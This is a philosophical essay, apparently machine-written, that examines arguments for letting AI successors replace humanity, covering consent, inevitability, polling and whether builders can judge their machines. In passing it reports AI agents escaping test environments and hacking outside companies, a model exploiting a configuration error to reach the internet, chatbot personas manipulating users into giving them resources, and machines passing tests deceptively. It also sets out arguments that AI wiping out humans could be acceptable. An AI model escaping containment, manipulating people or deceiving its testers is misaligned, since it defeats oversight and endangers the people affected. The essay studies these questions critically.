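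Rueda discusses a species descended from us through genetic enhancement, but the case for creating it is much the same as Shiller's. He constructs a principle that we should aim to create successors with substantially more valuable lives, and shows that a strictly impartial person might accept human extinction to achieve this. He then rejects the principle. One of his reasons is that large parts of the population would never agree, so the two species would probably have to live together, and one might try to dominate or destroy the other. Another is that earlier generations would bear heavy burdens for a benefit that might never arrive, because an asteroid or a nuclear war could end the project halfway.

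He also mentions that the improved beings might become dissatisfied with their own well-being and seek extinction in favour of something even better. Shiller's machines could face the same demand. They would have to step aside as soon as they could design machines with much better lives, and so would the machines after them. Shiller could reply that the first machines would already have the best possible lives, but this assumes there is a limit to how good a life can be and that we would reach it almost at once.

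### The objections Shiller answers

Shiller considers the objection that our imperfections make our lives better, since achievements matter more when they are difficult. He agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery. We don't teach our children to manage money badly so that they will appreciate being solvent later. If some struggle is good for us, we could build machines that struggle too, and even give them gambling problems or bad luck in love. This answers the objection, but the builders would then have caused the machines' problems, as parents usually haven't caused a son's gambling. They would have to explain to the machines why the problems were worth having.

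Others would rather improve human beings than replace them. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch, because nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and our problems come from complicated interactions between genes and environment. He adds that even perfected humans would need food and plenty of room. He may be right that improving humans would take more effort and resources, but people often knowingly pay more to restore an old house than a new one would cost.

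The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller argues that designed creatures could vary far more than we do, that humans have been a disaster for natural diversity, and that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If we still want some humans, he says, we could keep a token number in small communities. This concession changes his conclusion, because humanity would then shrink rather than go extinct.

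Shiller attributes much of the remaining reluctance to bias in favour of our own species. He invites sceptics to name something valuable in us that machines couldn't replace, and suggests naturalness, which he thinks would be arbitrary to prize so highly. But Cohen's argument for keeping valuable things that already exist doesn't depend on any such quality. For example, a man can refuse to exchange his old dog for a livelier one without believing that his dog has some virtue other dogs lack.

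### Whose well-being counts?

An example with invented numbers shows what Shiller's conclusion depends on. In a world of 100 people, each life has a score, and any life that scores above zero is worth living. The people alive now can have human children, replace themselves with machines, split the next generation's resources between human children and machines, or have human children but use up most of the resources themselves.

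| Choice | People alive now | Next generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human children | 100 at 60 = 6,000 | 100 humans at 60 = 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Replacement | 100 at 55 = 5,500 | 200 machines at 90 = 18,000 | 23,500 |
| Sharing | 100 at 60 = 6,000 | 50 humans at 60 and 100 machines at 90 = 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Depletion | 100 at 61 = 6,100 | 100 different humans at 20 = 2,000 | 8,100 |

Replacement leaves the people alive now slightly worse off, because some of them would have liked children, but it produces by far the highest total welfare. Even if machines used as many resources as we do, the total would still be higher than with human children, since 100 machines at 90 each would bring it to 14,500. So the efficiency of machines strengthens Shiller's case against an all-human future, but the case doesn't depend on it.

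If we count only the people who will exist whatever we decide, having human children scores 6,000 and replacement scores 5,500, so replacement is worse. It would still be worse if there were a million machines, each with a score of 9,000. The argument therefore depends on the premise that the well-being of beings who will exist only if we create them gives us a reason to create them, or at least to choose them over others. Without that premise, even a small loss to the living would defeat the argument.

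Timing can also matter a great deal on the restricted count. Suppose 200 aliens arrive who would live at 90 if we had no children and gave them the room, but who will die early, at a score of 10, if we send them away. They count because they exist whatever we do. Refusing them gives a total of 8,000 (6,000 for us and 2,000 for them), and admitting them gives 23,500. Someone who counts only those who exist anyway should therefore favour the aliens, but not the machines, over future human children, even though the aliens and the machines would have equally good lives. Someone who adds up all the well-being there will ever be has no such reason to distinguish them. We might still have a right to refuse the aliens, since adding up well-being ignores what belongs to whom, but they would at least have a claim we would need to answer.

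Unfortunately, depletion also comes out best on the restricted count, with 6,100 for the living. By that standard, we could ruin the next century for a trivial benefit to ourselves. This is Shiller's best argument, because people who escape his conclusion by ignoring beings who don't yet exist seem to lose their objection to wrecking the climate.

We could avoid both results by holding that we have a strong duty to ensure that whoever comes after us has a decent life, say a score of at least 50, and a much weaker reason to make good lives better. Depletion would then be wrong, because it leaves people at 20, while having human children at 60 would be all right. This distinguishes harming the future from benefiting it without relying on the difference between doing and allowing. Shiller's point about policies with mixed effects shows that we must give benefits some weight, but a benefit can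 matter enough to decide between two energy policies without mattering enough to require our extinction. The threshold will be somewhat arbitrary, and this view is less helpful to anyone who thinks that human lives fall below it.

Someone who thinks that good machine lives are worth creating could also choose to share the places between humans and machines. In the example, sharing takes nothing from the living and raises the total by half. Shiller's principle would still require giving up the remaining 50 human places, because that would add 6,000 to the next generation's score and lower the living's score by only 500. But a person can have some reason to create happy machines without having to keep creating them until there is no room for anyone else.

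### Successors as insurance

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose creating successors only if we were going to die out anyway. They have in mind a disaster slow enough to leave time to prepare, such as irreversible climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They think that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that if we can't save ourselves, we should try to save some of that value. They are comparing machines with nothing at all, whereas Shiller compares machines with human children, so someone can accept their proposal and reject his.

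Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother hopes that a robot will learn to imitate her seriously ill daughter and take the girl's place if she dies. They imagine humanoid robots that learn the memories, manners and tastes of particular people in a similar way. Other robots might draw on human experience in general. An algorithm would choose which people and traits to copy.

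Such robots would probably not be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça accept that much of the value of human life would then be lost, but they think some would remain, because the robots could preserve knowledge and behave well towards one another. The robots might also restart life from chemical components and guide its evolution towards creatures like us. What the robots preserved would matter more if such creatures might eventually inherit it.

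Alexandre Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, worries that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too soon. The effort they would put into creating successors might do more good if spent on preventing the disaster, including disasters caused by AI. Erler also doubts that successors would work as insurance against a hostile superintelligence, which could interfere with the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça suggested that a network of successors might be able to resist it. He replies that we would expect friendly machines powerful enough to protect our successors to be able to protect us too.

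In *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (2024), Lavazza and Vilaça answer that we can work on prevention and insurance at the same time. That is true, and Erler grants that it might be irresponsible to make no plans for the worst case. But money and talent spent on successors are not available for prevention. Also, fire insurance pays the person whose house burns down, whereas creating successors would benefit somebody else after we are dead. That makes it more like life insurance, and most people would want to spend a good deal on medical care before spending money on that.

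Erler's other doubt is about consciousness. He suspects that few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them unconscious, like a sleepwalker, even if we became brilliant pianists or finished a great novel that no conscious being would ever read. He then imagines a world of powerful systems like AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, making great advances in their fields with nobody there to notice. Such a world seems to have little value, so unconscious successors would be worth creating mainly for the chance that they would bring back conscious life.

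Erler thinks the case would be much stronger if the successors were conscious, and Lavazza and Vilaça suggest in their reply that research on hybrids of silicon and lab-grown human brain tissue might bring us closer to beings with some value. Their original paper considers keeping successors ready in case of a sudden disaster, but this would be harder if the successors were conscious. A robot that has never been switched on has presumably never felt anything. Switching it on to check that it worked, however, might create a conscious being with claims that don't depend on whether the disaster ever comes.

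### What would be bad about our extinction?

In 2025 the philosopher Émile Torres asked whether it would be so bad if a superintelligence caused our extinction. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. People who hold what Torres calls equivalence views think only the process matters. They think it would be terrible for a machine to kill billions of people, but that if everyone freely decided to have no children, the result need not be bad. They have no objection to Shiller's gentle extinction as long as it really is voluntary and painless.

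On further-loss views, being extinct is bad too, because it prevents future happiness or ends art, science and friendship. How someone judges replacement depends greatly on which of these losses they have in mind. A person who mainly regrets the loss of happy future lives could think that happier machines would more than make up for it. The belief that makes ordinary extinction look like the greatest possible disaster can therefore make replacement look like an improvement. For a person who regrets the end of human friendships or human singing, happier machines would not make up for the loss.

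Some people think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though Torres says most of them would condemn bringing this about by mass murder. Torres also warns that people who agree that "human extinction" would be bad may mean different things by it. Some writers use "human" to include any descendants of sufficient moral status, even machines. By that definition, machines that counted as such descendants could kill all of us without causing human extinction.

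In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replied that Torres dismisses the work of bioethicists and philosophers without properly reviewing it, and may have fallen for a "charismatic" threat that distracts us from better-supported ones. These may be fair complaints about how to do research and what to worry about, but they don't undermine the distinction between going extinct and being extinct. Torres was asking how to judge an extinction if it happened, which we can do without thinking it likely.

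Vilaça's stronger complaint is about a footnote in which Torres says that Vilaça's paper with Lavazza explores "digital eugenics". Torres has written elsewhere that digital eugenicists want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça answers that he and Lavazza don't want this, and that they advocate neither extinction nor replacement. He is right about their main argument, since people can plan what to leave behind without wanting to die, as they do when they make a will. But their plan also involves deciding which people are worth copying, and their paper asks whether to exclude criminals and favour the young. Selecting people in this way is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by eugenics than wanting to abolish biology is.

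## What do the builders owe other people?

Shiller asks what we should do with our resources, as if humanity would decide together, but in practice some people would build the successors and everyone else would have to put up with the result. If the machines turned out to be a disaster, some people would have inflicted it on the rest, whereas a disaster caused by Williams's aliens would be bad luck, because nobody on Earth brings them here.

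### Doing and allowing

Many philosophers think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot illustrated this with two rescues. In one, a driver hurrying to save five people from the tide learns that a man elsewhere also needs help. She can't save them all, and most of us think she may drive on and leave him to die. In the other, a man lies trapped on the road to the beach, and she can reach the five only by driving over him. Most of us think she may not do this, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

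People who decline to resist the aliens are at worst like the first driver. Williams's collaborators do more, because they help, but they too are joining something already under way. Suppose instead that an astronomer had invited the aliens, who would never have found us otherwise. She would bear a great deal of responsibility for their arrival, even though she didn't make them. So part of the builders' responsibility comes from bringing powerful newcomers into other people's lives, whoever made them. The builders are responsible for more than the astronomer, because they also have some influence over what the newcomers want. If she could have chosen between a kind civilisation and a cruel one, and sent her invitation without checking which one she was inviting, we would blame her for that too.

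Builders can share the blame for harm their machines do, even if the machines are free and rational and therefore responsible for what they decide. A builder might object that a mother usually isn't responsible for her grown son's crimes. This objection has some force, but we also blame people for what others do when they could foresee it and should not have taken the risk. A prison governor who leaves the gates open, for example, is partly to blame for the burglaries that escaped prisoners commit. If the machines are not responsible agents, the builders bear the blame alone.

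The gentlest kind of replacement, in which people live out their lives and have no children, is less clearly harmful. Whether anyone does harm depends on why people have no children. If couples prefer the company of machines, they have made their own decision. But if they wanted a child and couldn't afford one because machines had bid up the price of land and food, they have suffered a serious harm that the builders helped to cause.

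An impartialist may say that none of this matters if the outcome is better. Shiller distrusts the distinction, and someone who rejects it altogether will tell Foot's second driver to keep going. Those who accept it usually admit that it has limits, so perhaps she may drive over one man to save a million. A successionist could therefore concede that building our successors would harm people but argue that the gain is large enough to justify it.

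But the second driver has an excuse that the builders lack, because five people will drown if she stops. If a laboratory stops, no machine is harmed, because the machines don't exist yet. The builders would be harming people in order to create the beneficiaries, as if the driver had run over the man on her way to found a village further up the coast. Even if we would let her kill one person to save a million, we might not let her kill one to found the village, however happy its people would be. It would be different if existing people needed the machines, for instance to cure their diseases, but the machines could do that without replacing anyone.

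This argument won't persuade someone who thinks creating happy beings matters as much as rescuing existing ones. For everyone else, the fact that we would be creating our successors makes it harder to justify replacing people with them, even when the world would go better afterward.

### Who are "we"?

Sutton says that "we" should be proud of our part in the transition to designed minds, but very few of us have a part in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that in July 2026 Andrew Trask used LinkedIn to count 26,259 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is about one in every 300,000 people, and most of those employees don't decide what their company builds. The group is still a tiny part of humanity if we add the staff of other developers, the chip makers and the investors.

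Governments also have a say. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models. A government that can do this shares responsibility for the models it allows to be released. But most of the people affected by the decision cannot vote in the United States.

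The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who works at Microsoft, thinks only a small number of people in these companies want humanity to disappear, "but they happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He made the remark in a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. The essay also describes a 2017 conversation in which Larry Page, who then ran Google's parent company, argued that restraining the rise of digital minds would be wrong. Lanier has heard people at AI conferences say that having children makes a person too committed to the human species. If parents were disqualified for that reason, a large share of the world's adults would lose their say over whether there should be any more children.

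Sutton told the essay's author that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for AIs to wipe us out. He may accept that fate for himself, but he can't accept it on other people's behalf.

### Consent

Jan Kulveit, who works on AI safety, makes two objections about legitimacy in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay mostly about how successionist ideas spread. The first is that most humans want their children to inherit the future. Successionists would deny them this, and Kulveit thinks they could do so mainly by force or trickery, neither of which would make it right. The second is that people now alive have no moral right to make a decision as large as extinction for all the humans who might come later, and against the wishes of our ancestors.

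Wanting your children to inherit something doesn't always give them a right to it. Many dukes wanted their sons to sit in the House of Lords, and Parliament removed most of them anyway. But the sons kept their homes, and they could still vote and have children. The parents Kulveit has in mind want only for their children and grandchildren to have a future, which is about as modest as a parent's hopes can be.

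Kulveit's point about force and trickery is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement to Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. In the same conversation, Sutton called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, and recommended that people work towards their own local goals. He was warning people who want to control the future on humanity's behalf. But building machines to take over the planet is hardly a local goal, and arranging for humans to be replaced must be at least as aggressive as insisting that they stay.

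Each person can consent to human extinction only for themselves, even if most people agree to it. Many other changes don't need everyone's consent, and we would have very few inventions if they did. A majority can raise taxes or build a motorway, and the minority has to live with it. But if 60% of people tired of having children and voted for humanity to die out, their vote wouldn't entitle them to stop the other 40% from having children.

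If so, voluntary replacement would probably never be complete, because some people would surely want to go on raising families. Shiller faces the same difficulty, since he wouldn't prevent anyone from having natural children. Anyone who takes Sutton's concession seriously can look forward to a great many machines, but can't count on humans being gone.

People might also agree for bad reasons. Kulveit points out that some personas of ChatGPT 4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, have already persuaded people to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, and he expects later systems to be far better at manipulation. If machines talked humanity into making way for them, we would have the same reason to doubt humanity's consent as when an old man leaves everything to the nurse who isolated him from his family. Consent also requires information, much of which only the companies have. In a statement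 that Mowshowitz quotes, Jason Wolfe, who works at OpenAI, calls for democratic decisions about the pace of AI and says they are impossible if the public doesn't know how companies train their systems and use them internally, and what the risks are.

Kulveit's objection about future people is harder to defend as it stands. Humans who never exist can't complain that nobody asked them, and neither can machines that nobody builds. The appeal to our ancestors doesn't help much either. Most of them would have wanted us to keep their religion, but few people think we must. Minsky also thought that we owe something to the creatures whose lives and deaths produced us, but he took this as a reason to build heirs.

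Irreversibility gives Kulveit a better argument. If we decline to build our successors, people in a hundred years can still build them, perhaps after thinking more carefully, but if the successors replace us, no human can ever reconsider. Declining has a downside too, since people would have to live without whatever the machines might have brought them, but they could still change their minds. Kulveit allows that a wiser humanity might one day choose some sort of handover. He could hardly allow this if he thought no generation may ever decide for those after it, so his objection seems to be that we in particular are badly placed to decide now.

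### What have people told pollsters?

If people's consent matters, it is worth knowing what they want. Opinion polls provide some evidence of this, nearly all of it American, but they can't show whether machines would make good successors.

The most detailed survey is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted online with 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents read that superhuman AI means systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, that its proponents expect enormous benefits, and that its critics warn of extreme risks. Thirty percent thought that nobody should ever develop such systems, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control the systems and make them safe. Future of Life Institute's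 *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) combines these groups into 64% and reports that 5% support developing the systems as quickly as possible.

The institute isn't a neutral party. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that it released a public statement alongside the poll, calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and there is "strong public buy-in". The description that respondents read does seem reasonably balanced, though. The more important caution is that the two groups in the 64% want different things. The 34% object only to superhuman AI that might be dangerous.

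Some of the other questions came closer to replacement. The possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI according to 66% of respondents, and 65% said the same about machines replacing human decision-making. But 67% also said that solving all the major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop it. These answers show which considerations people take seriously, but not how they would weigh them against each other. Another 23% called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few of them may be successionists, but they could equally have thought extinction too unlikely to worry about.

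Bryson Gillette also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations and national regulators were among the most popular choices, and the companies developing it came fourth. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI or machine learning, at 52%. A national sample of 2,000 can't include many of them, so the figure is rough, but the builders may well disagree with everyone else about restricting development, which is where they would need everyone else's agreement.

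In a poll by Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of US adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slows development, while 9% would put speed first and 11% were unsure. Beliefnet, however, reports a survey in which 41% of young voters supported giving an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions, and 35% supported giving it control of the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war.

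Those young voters were willing to hand over a great deal of control, but people who want an AI to run the army so that fewer humans die presumably want humans to continue to exist. None of these pollsters asked whether people would accept being replaced. Their results give no reason to think that Americans have consented to it, and they are no evidence of what people in India or Nigeria would accept.

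### "It will happen anyway"

Of Bryson Gillette's respondents, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI and 64% opposed building it under current conditions, so at least three in ten must have held both views. Some people who work on AI go further and treat its arrival as settled. Kulveit quotes *The future of AI is already written*, an essay in which Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil argue that if we don't speed up the revolution, other people will start it without us.

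Unlike the arrival of alien ships already on their way, the arrival of machine successors depends on what people here choose. Builders who call it inevitable are partly predicting their own behaviour. They may well be right, but their prediction doesn't give them a reason to build the machines.

An engineer can fairly reply that she is one person, not humanity as a whole. If she resigned, her company would fill the post within a month, and if her company closed, a rival would finish the work. Let us suppose she is right, and her work makes no difference to whether the successors arrive.

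Building our successors can still be wrong even if someone else would have built them anyway. Derek Parfit imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have wronged him, which is absurd because they murdered him. Parfit concluded that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. Competing laboratories are in a similar position. Each can point to the others, but if we excuse each of them for that reason, we excuse all of them for something they did together.

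Parfit's gunmen both fire, though, whereas the engineer's replacement hasn't done anything yet. A closer case is a hired killer who knows that his client has a second man ready to shoot if he doesn't. The victim will die whatever the first man does, but the first man is a murderer only if he shoots. The second man's willingness to do it doesn't change that.

In his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, Williams described George, a chemist who badly needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he turns it down, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. Utilitarians seem committed to saying that George should take the job. Williams thought he would be right to refuse, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves,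 rather than for what other people do when we stand aside.

George's colleague says that George would do less damage than the other man, which is a better argument than "it will happen anyway". Many people in AI companies say something similar about themselves, and they may be right. An engineer who makes a dangerous system safer has a real reason to be there. But if she claims to make a difference, she can't later excuse a bad outcome as inevitable. Her argument also justifies only the work that improves the outcome, not bringing the successors forward by ten years, which would give everyone else ten years less to prepare or object.

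Builders can't use the claim that the result was inevitable to escape blame while still taking pride in it. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so the world would have had it without either of them, but we still admire both. By the same reasoning, builders can be blamed for a succession that would have happened without them. If they were blameless because they made no difference, they would deserve no credit either.

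An AI researcher could avoid this responsibility by taking pride only in explaining intelligence and leaving others to answer for what they did with the explanation, just as a physicist may be proud of having helped to explain nuclear fission and horrified by Hiroshima. That would fit the part of Sutton's case about human achievement. But he also wants us to be proud of giving rise to the transition, and people who take pride in the transition have to answer for it.

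### Can the builders decline?

How far competition compels the builders to act as they do is partly a factual question, and the events of 2026 give limited evidence. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that once AI systems automate AI research, progress might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

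The signatories wanted the option to slow down, but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying they don't want a pause. They also didn't mention replacement. By Trask's count, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, but many of them were senior.

The signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own, which is why they thought companies couldn't simply stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better for itself by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had raced. This makes restraint difficult but not impossible, because people escape such dilemmas by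 making agreements that they can check and enforce, and the signatories were asking for help with that. Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the signatories, wrote that no single actor is "willing to stop unilaterally". That is probably true, but it doesn't mean they are unable to.

Some companies have briefly paused training. In July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause training, according to Axios. In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the weaknesses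 they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Anthropic then announced a longer delay, though no accident had prompted it. On 30 November Amodei wrote that the company would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Amodei said he wanted stronger safeguards first and would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller research projects continued. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) covers both announcements and quotes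 Amodei as saying that only a law could make every company comply.

So a leading company can hold back for six weeks while its rivals carry on, which suggests that competition leaves it some choice. But a company that delays a model until January still intends to build it, and nobody has shown that a developer could give up the most capable systems altogether without another taking its place. The motives for delay may also be mixed. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' argument that a slowdown among the largest companies could entrench them just as smaller firms are trying to catch up. Even a sincere agreement among three or four companies would leave the decision to them, so it might make the succession safer without making it any more legitimate.

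Builders can be at fault for replacing people even if they don't intend to. A man who digs a deep hole beside his neighbour's house is at fault if the house falls down, even though he meant no harm. Most builders would say that they don't intend to replace anyone, and so have nothing to ask permission for. In November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of "Handoverism", meaning that it planned to hand power over to AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, thinks Anthropic has no plan for avoiding a handover, which would hardly be better than planning one.

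What people owe those they put at risk depends on how large the risk is, and experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticising the July statement in remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, describes the dispute as between a 2–20% chance and a 90% or higher chance that AI destroys civilisation. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately. People who distrust a bridge can also usually take another route, but nobody could opt out of the risk from AI.

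## Can creators judge whether their successors are worthy?

Williams stipulates that his aliens are kind, so his readers don't have to work out whether they are. A company that plans to build our successors has to make them benevolent and then find out whether it has succeeded.

Creating our successors could make our judgement of them either more reliable or less. Makers often know what went into their work, as a cook knows what went into a soup. But they may be biased in its favour. Few novelists could review their own books fairly, and people who use scaffolding have reason to worry if its builder certified it himself.

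### Do we understand what we design?

Sutton's contrast between replication and design assumes that makers understand what they design. He told Patel that designed intelligence is "intelligence that we do understand how it works". This would be true of a clock, whose designer can say what each wheel is for and, if it runs slow, find out why.

Developers don't design a language model in that sense. Training adjusts billions of numbers that nobody sets by hand. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads its research into what goes on inside such systems. In May 2026, at the Vatican's presentation of Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, which is about AI, he said, "We keep finding things that are mysterious, even unsettling," according to Revkin's *What to Think and Do as the Pope and an A.I. Founder*.

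Sutton might reply that this only shows what is wrong with language models, which he thinks mimic people and have no goals of their own. He expects other systems to overtake them. But the systems he prefers would learn from experience, by trying things and changing what they do to get more reward, and their designers would put even less into them. His example of progress is AlphaZero, which improved on the Go-playing program AlphaGo by doing without human knowledge. The designers of such a system would understand how it learns, and perhaps this is all Sutton means. But they could understand this completely without knowing what a particular machine had learned to want, just as a linguist could know exactly how people learn languages without understanding Hungarian.

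Designers choose what to reward, but a machine could come to care about something that merely accompanied the reward. Suppose a woman gives her dog a biscuit whenever she comes home and finds the sofa empty. She can't tell from the empty sofa whether the dog has learned to stay off it or to get down when it hears the car.

Sutton himself describes a version of this problem. He imagines an AI that sends a copy of itself away to study Indonesia or master a new game, and then wants to absorb what the copy has learned. He warns that the copy might bring back viruses or "hidden goals", and that the original could lose its mind. If a superintelligence can't be sure what is in a recent copy of its own mind, humans will presumably find it even harder to be sure what is in a mind much cleverer than theirs.

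Developers have already misjudged much weaker systems. In July and September 2026, OpenAI systems escaped restrictions built by the same people who had built the systems. These incidents bear on whether makers can tell that they have built successors as good as Williams's aliens. They do not refute the case in which the successors really are that good. If someone did build such beings, the misconduct of a 2026 model would count against them little, if at all, just as a great-grandfather's crimes would count little against his great-granddaughter.

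### What makers can test

Even if makers don't fully understand their machines, they can investigate them in ways that nobody could investigate the aliens. Williams's humans can only talk to the aliens and watch what they do. A developer can put the same system through thousands of invented emergencies, look for signs of deceit in its internal workings, then change the system and test it again.

Some of the evidence is poor, possibly because the makers produced it. A kind answer from a language model may be only politeness, and a more intelligent system might give the same answer to pass our test. What machines say about themselves is also unreliable. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that AI characters tend to spread when they claim to be conscious and arouse people's protective instincts. AI companies have the opposite incentive, and often instruct their systems to deny being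 conscious and to seem content with serving us. An alien might lie to us too, but we wouldn't have shaped what it said.

Testing also becomes less informative when makers can keep adjusting a machine until it passes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 designs are benevolent, and that a test passes 95 of them along with 180 of the other 900, or one in five. Then 275 designs pass, and about 35% of those are benevolent. Now suppose that makers adjust and retest each design that fails, up to five attempts in all, and that the adjustments change its test performance but not its character. Each of the 900 then has an independent one-in-five chance of passing on each attempt. Nearly all of the benevolent designs eventually pass, but so do about 605 of the others, so only about 14% of the designs that pass are benevolent.

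Some adjustments will make a machine better, and in those cases it is good engineering to adjust it and test again. But the makers see the same result whether they have improved the machine or only its score. They could guard against this by holding back some tests and never adjusting anything in response to them, or by letting someone else run tests they haven't seen.

The makers' advantage comes from having access to the machine, which they can share with others. If the aliens gave us complete copies of their minds, we could test those as thoroughly as anything we had built. If a company let independent researchers examine its systems, the researchers would be in as good a position to judge as the company's own staff, and would have less of a stake in the answer.

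### The makers' stake

Builders have a great deal at stake in the answer, and not only money. In a 2025 essay, Kulveit mainly tries to explain why successionism appeals to people who work on AI. He draws on a theory that the brain constantly makes predictions and tries to reduce its errors. Some errors come from conflicts between a person's own beliefs, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. The discomfort of such a conflict makes people receptive to any idea that removes it, so these ideas spread whether or not they are true.

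According to Kulveit, most people who make AI more powerful know the basic argument that we might not stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours. They continue anyway, and hardly anyone can bear to see themselves as the villain. It is also sad to think of human achievements becoming obsolete, and dreadful to think of everybody dying. People want to be on the winning side, too, and the last few centuries have taught them that new technology usually makes life better. Successionism addresses all of this by letting builders believe that they are heroes on the winning side and that the future will be good. Kulveit expects it to appeal most to those closest to the work.

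He doesn't claim that most builders become successionists. They can relieve the tension more easily by deciding that the risk is low, or that it is better for the good guys to get there first.

Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he discusses whether it is true only in a short appendix. In the comments on his essay, one critic calls it bad form to psychologise opponents before answering their arguments, and adds that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit largely accepts the second point, saying that he has similar concerns about how belief in doom spreads and that he could have used several examples instead of one. Another reader replies to the critic that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace the human race endanger humanity, and that it helps to know how a person comes to want this.

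Another commenter thinks most successionists never feel the fear or sadness that the essay attributes to them, because they assume progress is good and never seriously consider the downsides. This may well be true of many of them. It would count against Kulveit's account of their psychology, but it would hardly make the builders better judges, since someone who has never seriously considered that her machine might be bad can't vouch for it.

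Even if Kulveit is right about why builders believe their machines deserve the future, the belief could be true. A man may believe his wife is faithful because he couldn't stand the alternative, and she may in fact be faithful. But if he would have believed it either way, his friends learn nothing about her from his belief. Similarly, the rest of us learn little from a builder's certainty about her machines, but Kulveit's explanation doesn't weaken her arguments or test results, and we still have to answer them.

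People other than the builders can be biased too, because human beings have an obvious motive to find fault with anything that might replace them. Williams's impartial moralist worried about that kind of self-serving reluctance. So we can't dismiss the builders' verdict as biased and treat everyone else's as neutral.

Wishful thinking also doesn't explain every builder. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo 2026) describes a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories and expects an AI, which he hopes will be benevolent, to rule over us permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he told Teslo, though he thought it much better than everyone dying. He was talking about control rather than replacement, and he wasn't casting himself as a hero. But he also said that we can no longer stop superintelligence from arriving, and a man who believes that doesn't have to ask whether he should stop building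 it. Kulveit counts stories of inevitability among the ideas from which successionism is made, and sparing builders that question may be part of their appeal.

Some people have a more personal stake in this judgment. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the label leaves out a much larger group. Torres thinks most adherents of the dominant outlook in Silicon Valley want "posthumans" to take over from our biological species, but many of them reject successionism because they want to become the posthumans themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres is a fierce opponent of this outlook and may exaggerate how many people hold it. But anyone who expects to become a successor is judging whether the planet should go to someone like himself.

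Olah told his audience at the Vatican that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, such as staying in business and keeping up with the latest research. He also mentioned pride and ambition. He said the incentives will always influence the people in these companies, however sincere they are, so he wants "earnest, thoughtful critics" outside the companies. Olah co-founded one of these companies and gains little by saying that we shouldn't rely on them to judge themselves, so there is reason to believe him.

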